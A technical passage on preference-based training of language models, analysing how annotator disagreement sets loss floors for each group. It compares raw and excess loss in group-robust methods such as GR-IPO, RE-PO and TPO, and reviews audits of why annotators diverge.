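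The ranking assumption is also doubtful for contested preferences. Many annotation schemes have annotators mark a response as "slightly" or "much" better. On a politically divisive pair, each annotator may choose "much better" while the group splits evenly over which response that is. Using these ratings as soft labels then ranks the pair among the clearest when it belongs among the most divided, and isotonic regression cannot correct the order.

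### What two labels per pair can establish

For some losses, two labels per pair are enough to estimate the average lowest achievable loss without bias, even though they give little information about any single pair. Let $D$ be the rate at which two different members of the group disagree, averaged over pairs. On a pair with soft label $\eta$, they disagree with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$.

A model that predicts a share $q$ has its lowest expected squared error at $q=\eta$, where the error is $\eta(1-\eta)$. The average of this minimum over pairs is $D/2$. For the IPO loss, the average minimum is $D/(2\beta^2)$.

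The IPO result holds only if the policy can fit each pair's margin, the gap between its scores for the two responses. This is possible in principle if each prompt has a single pair. With three responses, all the margins come from the same three scores, so the policy may be unable to fit every margin. For the three people whose preferences form a cycle, the formula gives a floor of about 2,222 when $\beta$ is 0.01, but the best policy has margins of zero and a loss of 2,500.

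For the Bayes error, $D$ gives a range:

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} \;\le\; \text{Bayes error} \;\le\; D.$$

The Bayes error is at the lower end of the range if every pair has the same minority share $\varepsilon$, because the formula solves $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=D$ for that share. It is at the upper end if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. A fraction $2D$ of the pairs must then be evenly split, and each of those has an error of one half, so the Bayes error is $D$. Every other case lies in between, because a pair's minority share is a convex function of its disagreement rate. With $D=0.4$, the Bayes error is between 27.6% and 40%.

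The entropy floor of the DPO loss is a concave function of the disagreement rate. For a given average disagreement rate $D$, the floor is therefore lowest, at $2D\log 2$, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and highest when all pairs have the same disagreement rate. With $D=0.4$, the floor is between 0.555 and 0.590 nats. The range is never wider than about 0.08 nats, and it shrinks to zero as $D$ approaches one half.

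Narrowing the range takes more labels. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, show that $k$ independent labels per item identify the first $k$ moments of the distribution of soft labels. Squared error needs only two moments, but entropy involves all of them. Writing $m = 2\eta-1$ for the average preference on a pair,

$$H(\eta) = \log 2 - \frac{m^2}{2} - \frac{m^4}{12} - \frac{m^6}{30} - \cdots$$

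With choices coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the product of two members' labels averages $m^2$, as before, and the product of four members' labels averages $m^4$. No fixed number of labels gives the exact sum, but the terms shrink quickly for a divided group. For B, where $m$ is 0.1, the first two terms give 0.688.

Two labels also reveal whether a vague prediction is justified. Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of requiring a cast. If the scans are truly ambiguous, two doctors will often disagree about the same scan. If each scan is clear to a doctor but the model cannot tell them apart, the doctors will agree. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) expresses this as an identity for all items that receive the same calibrated prediction $q$:

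$$q(1-q) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)] + \text{Var}(\eta).$$

The left side is the model's squared error on these items. On the right, the first term is the floor, $D/2$, and the variance is the excess. For the group that leans 90% one way on half its pairs and 90% the other way on the rest, a model that predicts 50% throughout has a squared error of 0.25. Members disagree on 18% of pairs, so the floor is 0.09 and the remaining 0.16 is neglect. If they disagreed on half the pairs, the floor would be 0.25 and the excess would be zero.

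For any model, calibrated or not, developers can estimate the excess directly. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be two members' labels, with 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. Because the labels are independent given the pair,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-Y_1)(q-Y_2)\big] = (q-\eta)^2,$$

which is the model's excess squared error on that pair. Averaging the products over a group's pairs estimates its excess, with no separate estimate of the floor.

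### Bracketing the floor and allowing for sampling error

A few-label plug-in estimate is below the floor on average, and the expected loss of any model on new labels is at or above it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{plug-in estimate}] \;\le\; \text{floor} \;\le\; \text{expected loss of any fitted model}.$$

The left inequality holds for both the Bayes error and the entropy because both are concave functions of the share, so random variation in the share lowers their average. The right inequality follows from the definition of a floor. Together they limit how much neglect there can be, since a model's excess cannot be larger than the gap between its loss and the lower end. If a model trained on that group alone has a lower loss on new labels, the first model's excess is at least the difference between the two losses.

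For log loss, $2D\log 2$ is a better lower end than the plug-in entropy, which averages half as much when each pair has two labels. In the running example, the model predicts 70% for A and 55% for B. Suppose every pair in each group resembles the one in the example and developers know $D$ exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate $D$ | 18% | 49.5% |
| Model's log loss | 0.441 | 0.688 |
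| Floor | 0.250 to 0.325 | 0.686 to 0.688 |
| Excess | 0.116 to 0.192 | 0 to 0.002 |

Two labels per pair are thus enough to show that A is neglected and B is not, even under log loss.

$D$ is also uncertain when it is estimated from a sample. If $n$ independent pairs each have two labels, the standard error of $D$ is $\sqrt{D(1-D)/n}$. With 1,000 pairs and a disagreement rate of 40%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for $D$ is then about 37% to 43%, which widens the range for the Bayes error from 28–40% to 24–43%. In B's case, the lower end of the entropy range has a standard error of 0.022 nats, far more than the gap of 0.002 in the table.

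The product estimate is often more precise because much of the label noise cancels. With 1,000 pairs like the example, A's excess squared error would be 0.040 with a standard error of 0.004, and B's would be zero with a standard error of 0.008. With 200 pairs, the standard errors would be 0.009 and 0.017, and the difference between the groups would be only about two standard errors from zero.

These calculations assume that a new member of the group provides each label. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) states the same condition when it shows that the average of $k$ labels is an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with variance $\eta(1-\eta)/k$. Many datasets instead use a small panel that labels everything, so the results describe the panel, and labeling more pairs does not make the panel more representative of the group. Suppose annotators' rates of disagreement with the rest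 of the group have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 annotators, the standard error of $D$ is about 4.5 percentage points, no matter how many pairs they compare.

To calculate a confidence interval for a group, developers need annotators sampled from that group and pairs that represent the prompts on which they measure the model's loss. If they calculate the interval by resampling, they should resample whole annotators and whole prompts instead of single labels, because labels from the same person or about the same prompt tend to be similar. If they plan to act on the group with the highest excess, they must also adjust each interval for the number of groups compared, since the highest of ten noisy estimates will usually be too high.

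Resampling does not account for the bias from having few labels. Inoshita reports the resampling interval separately from the range across estimators, and accepts a claim only if it holds at the least favourable end of both. Inoshita also splits each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the floor and the other to score the classifier. Otherwise the same chance agreement could affect both numbers.

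### A human ceiling from five designers

Dataset papers often report a human ceiling, the accuracy at which one annotator predicts the others, as a limit for models. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) does so for graphic design. Ten professional designers, in two panels of five, compared the outputs of four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 480 pairs per criterion. The paper reports a ceiling of 74.1%, which it describes as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four.

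Their formula, however, divides the larger side's votes by five, which includes the designer's own vote. Removing that vote matters most on 3–2 splits. The remaining votes are then tied 2–2 for a designer on the larger side, which counts as half right, and 3–1 against a designer on the smaller side.

| Votes | Share of pairs | Published formula | Own vote removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
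| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | | 74.1% | 60.2% |

The published ceiling is one minus the plug-in Bayes error with five labels, so it is too high on average. If the panel chose by coin toss, this ceiling would average 68.75%, though no model could predict the panel's choices better than 50% of the time.

The vote shares also give the disagreement rate, $D$. In a 4–1 vote, 40% of the possible pairings of designers disagree, and in a 3–2 vote, 60% do, which makes $D$ 42.4%. The Bayes error is then at least 30.5%, so no model could predict a random designer's choice more than 69.5% of the time. Predicting a designer's choice from the majority of the other four is 60.2% accurate, so the best possible accuracy lies between 60.2% and 69.5%. With five votes per pair, the entropy series narrows the range for the log-loss floor from 0.588–0.615 nats to 0.608–0.613.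 These figures ignore sampling error, which could be considerable with only five designers per panel.

Zhu and colleagues compare their ceiling with the 61.1% accuracy of a small model trained on the dataset. The model's task was to predict the panel's majority, which is easier than predicting one designer's vote and has a different ceiling, so the 13-point gap does not measure excess error.

They also give a ceiling of 76.7%, which assumes that a perfect model is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and right half the time on 3–2 votes. This treats a lone dissenter as wrong and a 3–2 vote as a sign that the group is evenly split. But five people drawn at random from an evenly split group would vote 5–0 or 4–1 more than a third of the time, and five drawn from a group with a clear majority can vote 3–2.

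The paper attributes the designers' disagreement to individual noise around a weak shared ranking, because majority votes rarely formed cycles. Conflicting factions could produce cycles, but they don't have to. If three designers rank the images in one order and two in exactly the reverse, the larger faction wins every vote and there is no cycle. The rarity of cycles is therefore weak evidence against persistent disagreement.

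### Treating dissent as a labelling error

The floor calculations above count a dissenting label as a real choice by a member of the group. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead assume that each pair has one noise-free preference and that a label contradicting it is a mistake. Their method estimates how likely each label is to be correct by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing hidden quantities and refitting the model to those guesses.

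Let $p$ be the model's probability for the response that an annotator chose, and $\rho$ the annotator's estimated reliability. The first step computes the confidence that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\rho}{p\rho + (1-p)(1-\rho)}.$$

The second step trains the model on the recorded label with weight $w$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-w$. It also sets each annotator's reliability to the average confidence in that person's labels. In practice, both updates run on small batches.

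Suppose a member of group A prefers the second response and the reliability $\rho$ is 90%. When the model predicts 70% for the first response, the confidence in this member's label is 79%. It falls to 50% at a prediction of 90% and to 32% at 95%, where training mostly pushes against the label. If reliability stays at 90%, the best fit is that everyone in A prefers the first response and a tenth of the labels are errors. A reliability of 100%, with 90% of A preferring the first response, fits the same choices equally well.

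Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values, but the theorem assumes that the model's probabilities already match the noise-free preferences, which is exactly what is unknown in the example. The estimates closely tracked the true reliability in their tests, but those tests flipped labels at random, so they do not show what happens when annotators consistently prefer something else.

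Adding the method to DPO improved results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training data for these runs did not identify annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from a single annotator. Mistral's win rate was sensitive to the starting reliability, reaching 35.5% at 0.9 but only about 31% at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

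On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. Most annotators received reliabilities near 1, but some received much lower ones. Some low-confidence labels in the other dataset were clearly mistakes. In one, the prompt asked for a single category number, but the preferred response continued with pages of unrelated problems. However, an annotator can also receive a low reliability by consistently holding a minority view. The win rate cannot distinguish minority views from mistakes, because a language model judges the responses, not the annotators whose labels lost weight.

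## Training experiments that compare raw loss with excess loss

To show whether raw loss misdirects training, an experiment needs at least one group with a high loss floor. It must also measure how well the model serves each group without counting that group's floor. The main test of group-robust training on a language model's preference data has no group with a high floor.

### Majority answers as labels

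In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues tested GR-IPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They used data from Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country, gave the question and its options, and asked for the best response, which the model gave as a letter. They first trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to give each country's most popular answer, then continued with either IPO or GR-IPO on pairs of answers. In each pair, the winner was the most popular answer and the loser was another option picked at random.

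Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO had a lower test loss and higher accuracy than IPO on the worst-off country, and its losses varied less between countries. It gave extra weight to groups 2 and 5, which already had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the numbers follow the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Both had more data than India or China, so scarce data would not explain their low accuracy.

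This way of choosing winners removes each country's internal split from the labels. A country's most popular answer wins every comparison, whether 99% or 51% of the country chose it, and on a question with several options an answer could win with 40%. The soft label is always 100%, so the loss floor is zero for every country. If the labels came from real people's choices, a two-option question that splits a country 55/45 would have an IPO floor of 2,475 at the setting used here, barely below the starting loss of 2,500.

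Each country's raw loss was therefore also its excess loss relative to all possible models. The gains show that extra weight can help when some countries' majority views are harder for a model to predict, which is a form of neglect. They provide little evidence about how GR-IPO treats a country whose people disagree with each other.

Division could still have an indirect effect. When two answers are almost tied, a few respondents decide which one wins, and a model has little chance of predicting the winner on a new question. A divided country might then have a high test loss that extra weight would not lower. Comparing results on close and lopsided questions would reveal this, but each test set is only a tenth of the data, or about 31 items for China and 71 for Japan. At 70% accuracy, a single country's result has a standard error of 5 to 8 percentage points.

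Ramesh and colleagues had a more direct measure in their simulations because they knew each group's true rewards. Two groups compared pairs drawn from eight possible responses, and the response with the higher reward always won. The groups differed in size, in how far apart the compared responses were, or in both. For each group, the researchers calculated the reward error, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the trained model ranked highest. Reward error has no floor above zero, because even in a group with noisy labels it would be zero whenever the model ranked the group's best response highest.

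In the main simulations, GR-DPO and GR-IPO had lower worst-case loss and lower worst-case reward error than ordinary training or weighting by group size. In another version, where both groups used the same features and one was harder to learn, GR-IPO still had lower worst-case loss than IPO but higher worst-case reward error, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. GR-DPO had the lowest reward error. Lowering the worst group's loss therefore does not guarantee that the model serves that group better, even without noise. None of these simulations included a noisy group, so they cannot show whether noise would increase a group's weight.

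### Adding noise to some groups

Regression makes the effect of noise easy to isolate. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, write a group's expected squared error under a linear model with coefficients $\theta$ as

$$L_g(\theta) = (\theta-\beta_g)^\top \Sigma_g\,(\theta-\beta_g) + \sigma_g^2,$$

where $\beta_g$ holds the best coefficients for the group, $\Sigma_g$ describes its inputs, and $\sigma_g^2$ is the error that remains at the best coefficients. Regret removes $\sigma_g^2$, so making a group noisier does not change the solution.

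Mo and colleagues prove that, at the minimax-regret solution, groups are often tied for the largest excess loss, as A and B were when they had to share a prediction. They apply the method to kidney-transplant data from hundreds of centres and extend the guarantee to unseen groups that resemble the observed ones.

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which groups differed in both noise and best fit. Half of the 50 groups followed the curve $x^2$ with a noise variance between 1 and 2, and the other half followed $x^2+1$ with a noise variance of at most 0.1. Worst-case training moved the fit towards the noisy groups' curve, while minimax regret produced a curve halfway between the two.

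They also proposed a way to avoid fitting a separate model for each group's baseline. Alongside the main model $h$, they train a second model $f$ to find predictable errors:

$$\min_h\ \max_g\ \max_f\ \mathbb{E}_g\big[2\,(Y-h(X))\,f(X) - f(X)^2\big].$$

Random noise in the label $Y$ averages out of this expression. The best $f$ is the gap between the true average of $Y$ and the prediction, and with that $f$ the expression equals the average squared gap, which is the group's excess squared error. In the running example, this is 0.04 for A and zero for B. The method needs only one label per item. In practice, $f$ is fitted to data, so the method can miss neglect or count chance patterns as neglect.

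The more realistic test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, with four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The hair-colour labels have no noise, so Hastings and colleagues added some by replacing the label with a coin toss for half of the dark-haired women and men. This made a quarter of the labels in those groups wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell below the best achievable accuracy in each group.

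| Labels | Method | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Worst-case loss | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Original | Minimax regret | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Original | Second model | 7.4 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Noisy | Worst-case loss | 3.6 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| Noisy | Minimax regret | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Noisy | Second model | 4.7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

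With the original labels, worst-case loss and minimax regret gave almost identical results. After the researchers added noise to the dark-haired groups' labels, worst-case training nearly tripled the shortfall for blond men, whose labels had not changed. Of these experiments, this one isolates the effect of noise most clearly, because the two versions of the data differed only in the noise.

Part of the damage may come from how the researchers chose which training epoch to report. For every method, they chose the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. No model can exceed 75% accuracy on groups where a quarter of the labels are wrong, so this criterion also favours the noisy groups. They ended up reporting the second epoch for worst-case training, but the eighth and tenth for the other two methods. They also didn't report how much the results varied between runs.

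CelebA is also an unusually easy case for regret. Hair colour defines the groups, so a model that always answers "blond" is perfect for blond men, which makes the baseline simple to find. Preference groups have no such shortcut. Even on CelebA, the extra computation was considerable. Minimax regret took about 12.5 hours in total, and the second-model method took about 7.5.

### Groups with different recorded information

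A high floor can also come from missing information. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) study patients who have had different medical tests. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has extra tests, the group with extra tests has a lowest achievable loss no higher than the other's. This is because a model for that group can ignore the extra tests and make the same predictions as any model for the other group. The proof requires only that the model class allow this.

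The same applies to preference data. If developers know annotators' ages and occupations in one country but not in another, the second country can have a higher loss floor even when the two populations are equally divided. Giving that country more weight in training would not supply the missing information.

Konti and colleagues set each group's baseline to the held-out loss of models trained on that group alone, minus a margin for sampling error. They tested the approach in simulations with known floors and on three medical datasets: a US health survey (NHANES), heart patients from four hospitals (Fed-Heart), and breast-imaging records (EMBED). The table shows the largest excess loss in any group for models with the same architecture, trained on either raw or excess loss.

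| Data | Trained on raw loss | Trained on excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Fed-Heart | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| EMBED | 0.177 | 0.165 |
| Simulation, some tests shared | 0.508 | 0.387 |
| Same, with extreme size differences | 0.672 | 0.653 |
| Simulation, no tests shared, 100 in smallest group | 0.270 | 0.124 |
| Same, with 30 in smallest group | 0.460 | 0.195 |

Training on excess loss made little difference on the real data, except in Fed-Heart, where the result was worse. In NHANES, the groups' estimated floors were close together, between 0.242 and 0.279, so there was little to correct. The researchers therefore built a version of NHANES in which each group had different features and the floors were further apart. Excess loss gave the best result there, 0.278, but only when combined with an extra term that aligned the groups' internal representations. Without that term,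 excess loss gave 0.295, which was worse than the better raw-loss model's 0.284.

On Fed-Heart, unreliable baselines interfered with the comparison. The Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin lowered its estimated floor from 0.238 to 0.076. The margin for the Cleveland hospital was about half as large, so Switzerland appeared more neglected because it was small. The evaluation uses the same estimates, which makes it hard to say which model was better. Each objective did better on the measure it was not trained on. Training on excess loss gave a lower worst-group raw loss than training on raw loss (0.558 against 0.589), but a higher worst-group excess.

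In EMBED, group sizes ranged from 65 to 73,040 records, and ordinary training left the worst group with an excess loss of 2.587. Training with either robust objective removed most of that excess. The paper's headline figure, a 79% reduction in worst-group loss, comes from a version of EMBED in which the groups share no features. The full method's loss there was 1.051, compared with 4.984 for a baseline weighted by group size. Training on raw loss with the same architecture reached 1.004, so subtracting a floor cannot explain the improvement.

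Excess loss has a clearer advantage in the simulations. All simulated patients came from one population, and the groups differed only in size and in which tests they had. In the first simulation, the largest group had 4,000 patients and very noisy tests, so its floor was 1.01, barely below the 1.10 loss of a model that ignores the tests. The smallest group had 100 patients and accurate tests, with a floor of 0.15. Training on raw loss brought the largest group within 0.02 of its floor but left the smallest 0.51 above its own. When the size differences were extreme, the two objectives performed almost equally, because the model did so poorly on the smallest group that this group also had the highest raw loss.

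In every simulation, however, the noisiest group was the largest and the smallest group had the most accurate tests. This arrangement favours excess loss the most, because a large group's floor is easy to estimate. No simulation included a small group with noisy data, which would be a harder case. EMBED may contain such a group, since its smallest group also has the highest estimated floor, 0.897. But that group has only 65 records, so the estimate could be high because the group is hard to predict or because the models had too little data.

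### Neglect from scarce data

Some experiments isolate neglect by removing noise from the preference labels. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, then trains the language model to raise the average reward of the group with the lowest reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested what happens when that group supplies little data. In one task, a small language model continued film reviews. The simulated majority preferred concise text, while the minority's score gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to conciseness. Each group's labels were perfectly consistent because the response with the higher score always won.

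The table gives the minority's average score. With the true rewards in place of learned ones, the same kind of training reached 0.808.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

The minority's preferences were the same in every row, and its labels had no noise. The shortfall from 0.808 therefore reflects how poorly the reward models learned those preferences, and it grew as the minority's data became scarcer. SharedRep-RLHF reduces the shortfall by letting the groups' reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, so each group needs only a few parameters of its own. This works here because both groups value conciseness.

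The results were less consistent on grade-school maths problems, where the majority wanted short, correct answers and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. Sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. At 5%, the minority's score was 0.288 with SharedRep-RLHF and 0.137 with MaxMin-RLHF. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better. MaxMin-RLHF's score was higher at 1% (0.239) than at 5%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were large. Sharing may reduce accuracy once there is enough data to learn a group's preferences separately, but these results are too erratic to show where that point is.

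Mukherjee and colleagues also state a lemma that appears to link disagreement to poor service, but it cannot hold for rewards in general. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal response distribution has the highest entropy. If this were true, MaxMin-RLHF would concentrate on the group with the weakest preferences between responses, much as worst-case loss does, because weak preferences spread the ideal distribution most widely. However, adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal distribution. Comparison data do not determine that constant, so MaxMin-RLHF needs some way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, just as worst-case loss needs a calibration constant. The experiments avoid the problem because the researchers defined the scores themselves.

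### Guarding against errors in a group's labels

Instead of measuring a group's noise, developers can train as if some labels might be wrong. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend DPO to guard against three kinds of change after training: in the mix of groups, in the prompts, and in people's preferences. For preferences, they assume that up to a share $\rho$ of the labels for each recorded comparison could be reversed, and they minimise the loss in the worst such case. If $m$ is the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, the loss becomes

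$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\,\max(m,0).$$

Under DPO, the gap can widen without limit when every recorded choice agrees. The added penalty prevents this. When $\rho$ is below one half, TPO's loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where the model predicts a probability of $1-\rho$ for the chosen response, or 90% if $\rho = 0.1$.

When the data already contain dissent, the penalty adds hypothetical reversals to the real ones. If a share $\eta$ of the group prefers the first response, the best prediction becomes $\eta(1-\rho)$, as long as this is at least one half. With $\rho = 0.1$, the best prediction falls from 90% to 81% for A and from 55% to 50% for B, so the model no longer predicts B's slight preference.

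TPO still bases its group weights on a loss with no baseline subtracted. In the example, the lowest achievable value of the new loss is 0.486 for A and 0.693 for B, compared with 0.325 and 0.688 under ordinary log loss. The gap between the groups is smaller, but B still gets more weight when the model is at its best for both. Choosing a larger $\rho$ for a divided group would raise its loss further, whereas subtracting the group's lowest achievable loss would reduce it. TPO limits how far the weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. If A and B are the same size and the limit is 0.2, B's weight cannot exceed 70%.

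The tests used a dataset of emotional text with comparisons labelled by reward models. The six groups were clusters of similar prompts and responses, not groups of people. When the mix of groups changed, a model with half a billion parameters had the following accuracy on its worst group:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% |
| TPO, group weights only | 76.8% |
| TPO, label protection only | 78.0% |
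| TPO, prompt protection only | 80.4% |
| TPO, all three | 81.7% |

Group weighting alone, which Jian and Yang describe as equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method, made little difference even for this kind of change. With a billion-parameter model, it was slightly worse than DPO (83.39% against 83.44%). Most of the benefit came from training on slightly altered prompts.

A separate test reversed some of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean labels. TPO did best when many labels were wrong and the reversals targeted the clearest comparisons, while a competing method designed for random errors did best when the reversals were random. As in the tests of RE-PO, the reversed labels were mistakes by construction, so the results do not show how TPO treats a group whose members really disagree.

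### Varying noise and service separately

None of these experiments varies noise and neglect independently in preference data. An experiment that did would need the four kinds of group in the table, which gives illustrative losses in nats. "Clear" means that 90% prefer the first response, and "divided" means that 60% do. The model predicts these shares correctly for the well-served groups. For the neglected groups, it predicts 70% for the clear one and 40% for the divided one.

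| Group | Raw loss | Excess loss | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, well served | 0.325 | 0 | The majority in the film-review task |
| Clear, neglected | 0.441 | 0.116 | The minority in the film-review task |
| Divided, well served | 0.673 | 0 | Dark-haired groups in noisy CelebA |
| Divided, neglected | 0.754 | 0.081 | None with a known floor |

Raw loss ranks both divided groups above both clear ones, regardless of how well the model serves them, while excess loss ranks both neglected groups first. The missing combination, a group that is both divided and neglected, matters because a baseline estimated from a small, divided group is especially likely to be too high and hide the neglect.

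An experiment could fill the gap with simulated annotators and real prompts and responses:

1. Give each group a known reward function and a known probability of choosing each response, so that its floor is known exactly.
2. Vary the amount of disagreement and the amount of training data separately. For example, combine splits of 90/10 and 60/40 with 300 and 10,000 records per group.
3. Train the same model on average loss, raw worst-case loss, excess loss with the true floors, and excess loss with floors estimated from the data. The difference between the last two would show how much harm baseline errors cause.
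4. Measure excess loss and reward error on new prompts, and use excess loss to decide when to stop training. Choosing by raw accuracy would favour the noisy groups again, as it may have done in CelebA.
5. Repeat the experiment with the levels of noise and data swapped between groups, in case one group's preferences are simply easier to learn.

The same design could distinguish the causes of the loss floor. Researchers could produce the same 60/40 split either from members who choose inconsistently or from two camps with fixed preferences, then test whether showing the model each annotator's earlier choices lowers its loss only in the second case.

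## Studies of why annotators disagree

Simulated annotators disagree for whatever reasons their designers choose. To find out why real annotators disagree, researchers audit labelled data by collecting items that split the annotators and looking for causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited two datasets of chatbot responses whose creators had previously published only combined labels.

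### How often annotators diverge

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose the better response or called a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

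"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair "diverging" if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2 24% do. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so a loss floor estimated from it would be too low.

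The share of diverging pairs also depends on how many people label each pair. Suppose every annotator independently picks the better response 88% of the time. Three annotators would then split on 32% of pairs, four on 40% and five on 47%, although the people and the pairs are the same. The annotators of the two datasets also answered different questions, so the rates of 39% and 24% don't show that MultiPref's annotators were more divided.

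### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues drew up their list of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether their coding agreed. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Type | Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
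| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

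Length was the most common cause of disagreement. One model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. A task can also be unclear, as with the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described the database software in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input.

These frequencies depend on the prompts as well as the annotators. MultiPref includes requests from a collection designed to test harmlessness, which probably explains why it has many more disputes over refusals than HelpSteer2. An audit that compares groups would therefore have to give them all the same prompts. The samples are also small, so each percentage is uncertain by several points.

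### From a sensible reason to a signal

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". If so, much of the loss floor would come from persistent disagreement. The taxonomy makes this plausible but doesn't establish it.

The coders inferred the reasons from the examples without asking the annotators. None of their ten categories covers a person who misread a response or clicked without much thought. (The "errors" are mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently.) A careless choice between a long response and a short one would therefore count as a disagreement about length. The coders agreed with each other moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this agreement shows only that they read the examples in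 similar ways.

The audit also lacks a comparison group. Responses often differ in length or format even when annotators agree. If 38% of agreed pairs differed in length as noticeably as the diverging ones, length would explain little of the disagreement over the others. Researchers could test this by having coders examine a mix of agreed and diverging pairs without knowing which were which.

Even if the coders found the right cause, a single choice doesn't show whether the annotator would make it again. Significant preferences in both directions fit the authors' interpretation better than slight ones do, since people who barely care have less reason to call a response significantly better. But an annotator can also form a strong preference by misreading.

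MultiPref's existing labels could provide a further test of whether some annotators have a lasting taste for brevity. Zhang and colleagues report that 189 people labelled about 225 pairs each. If the taste is lasting, annotators who chose the shorter response unusually often in half of their pairs should also do so in the other half. Each annotator's rate in each half would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal large differences in taste.

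### Reward models on divided pairs

Developers usually train a reward model on the majority's choice for each pair. Zhang and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on 500 pairs from each dataset. A version that predicted HelpSteer2's scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner and 0.86 points apart when most of them called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences in both directions. The model thus scored the responses in the most divided pairs nearly as far apart as those in the agreed pairs.

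Such a model can give a divided group a high excess loss on top of its high floor. On MultiPref's agreed pairs, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79%. With the same confidence on an evenly split pair, its loss would be 0.90 nats, about 0.20 above the floor. Training on every annotator's label lowered the average confidence on agreed pairs to 67%, which would leave an excess of only 0.06 on an evenly split pair. Part of a divided group's loss may therefore be neglect that developers can reduce by keeping the minority's labels, without giving the group more weight.

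Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. Their main version gives each response a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. The difference between the two rewards then has its own distribution, and the model reads annotators' answers from it:

- a difference of less than 0.5 either way is a tie;
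- a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference;
- anything larger is a significant preference.

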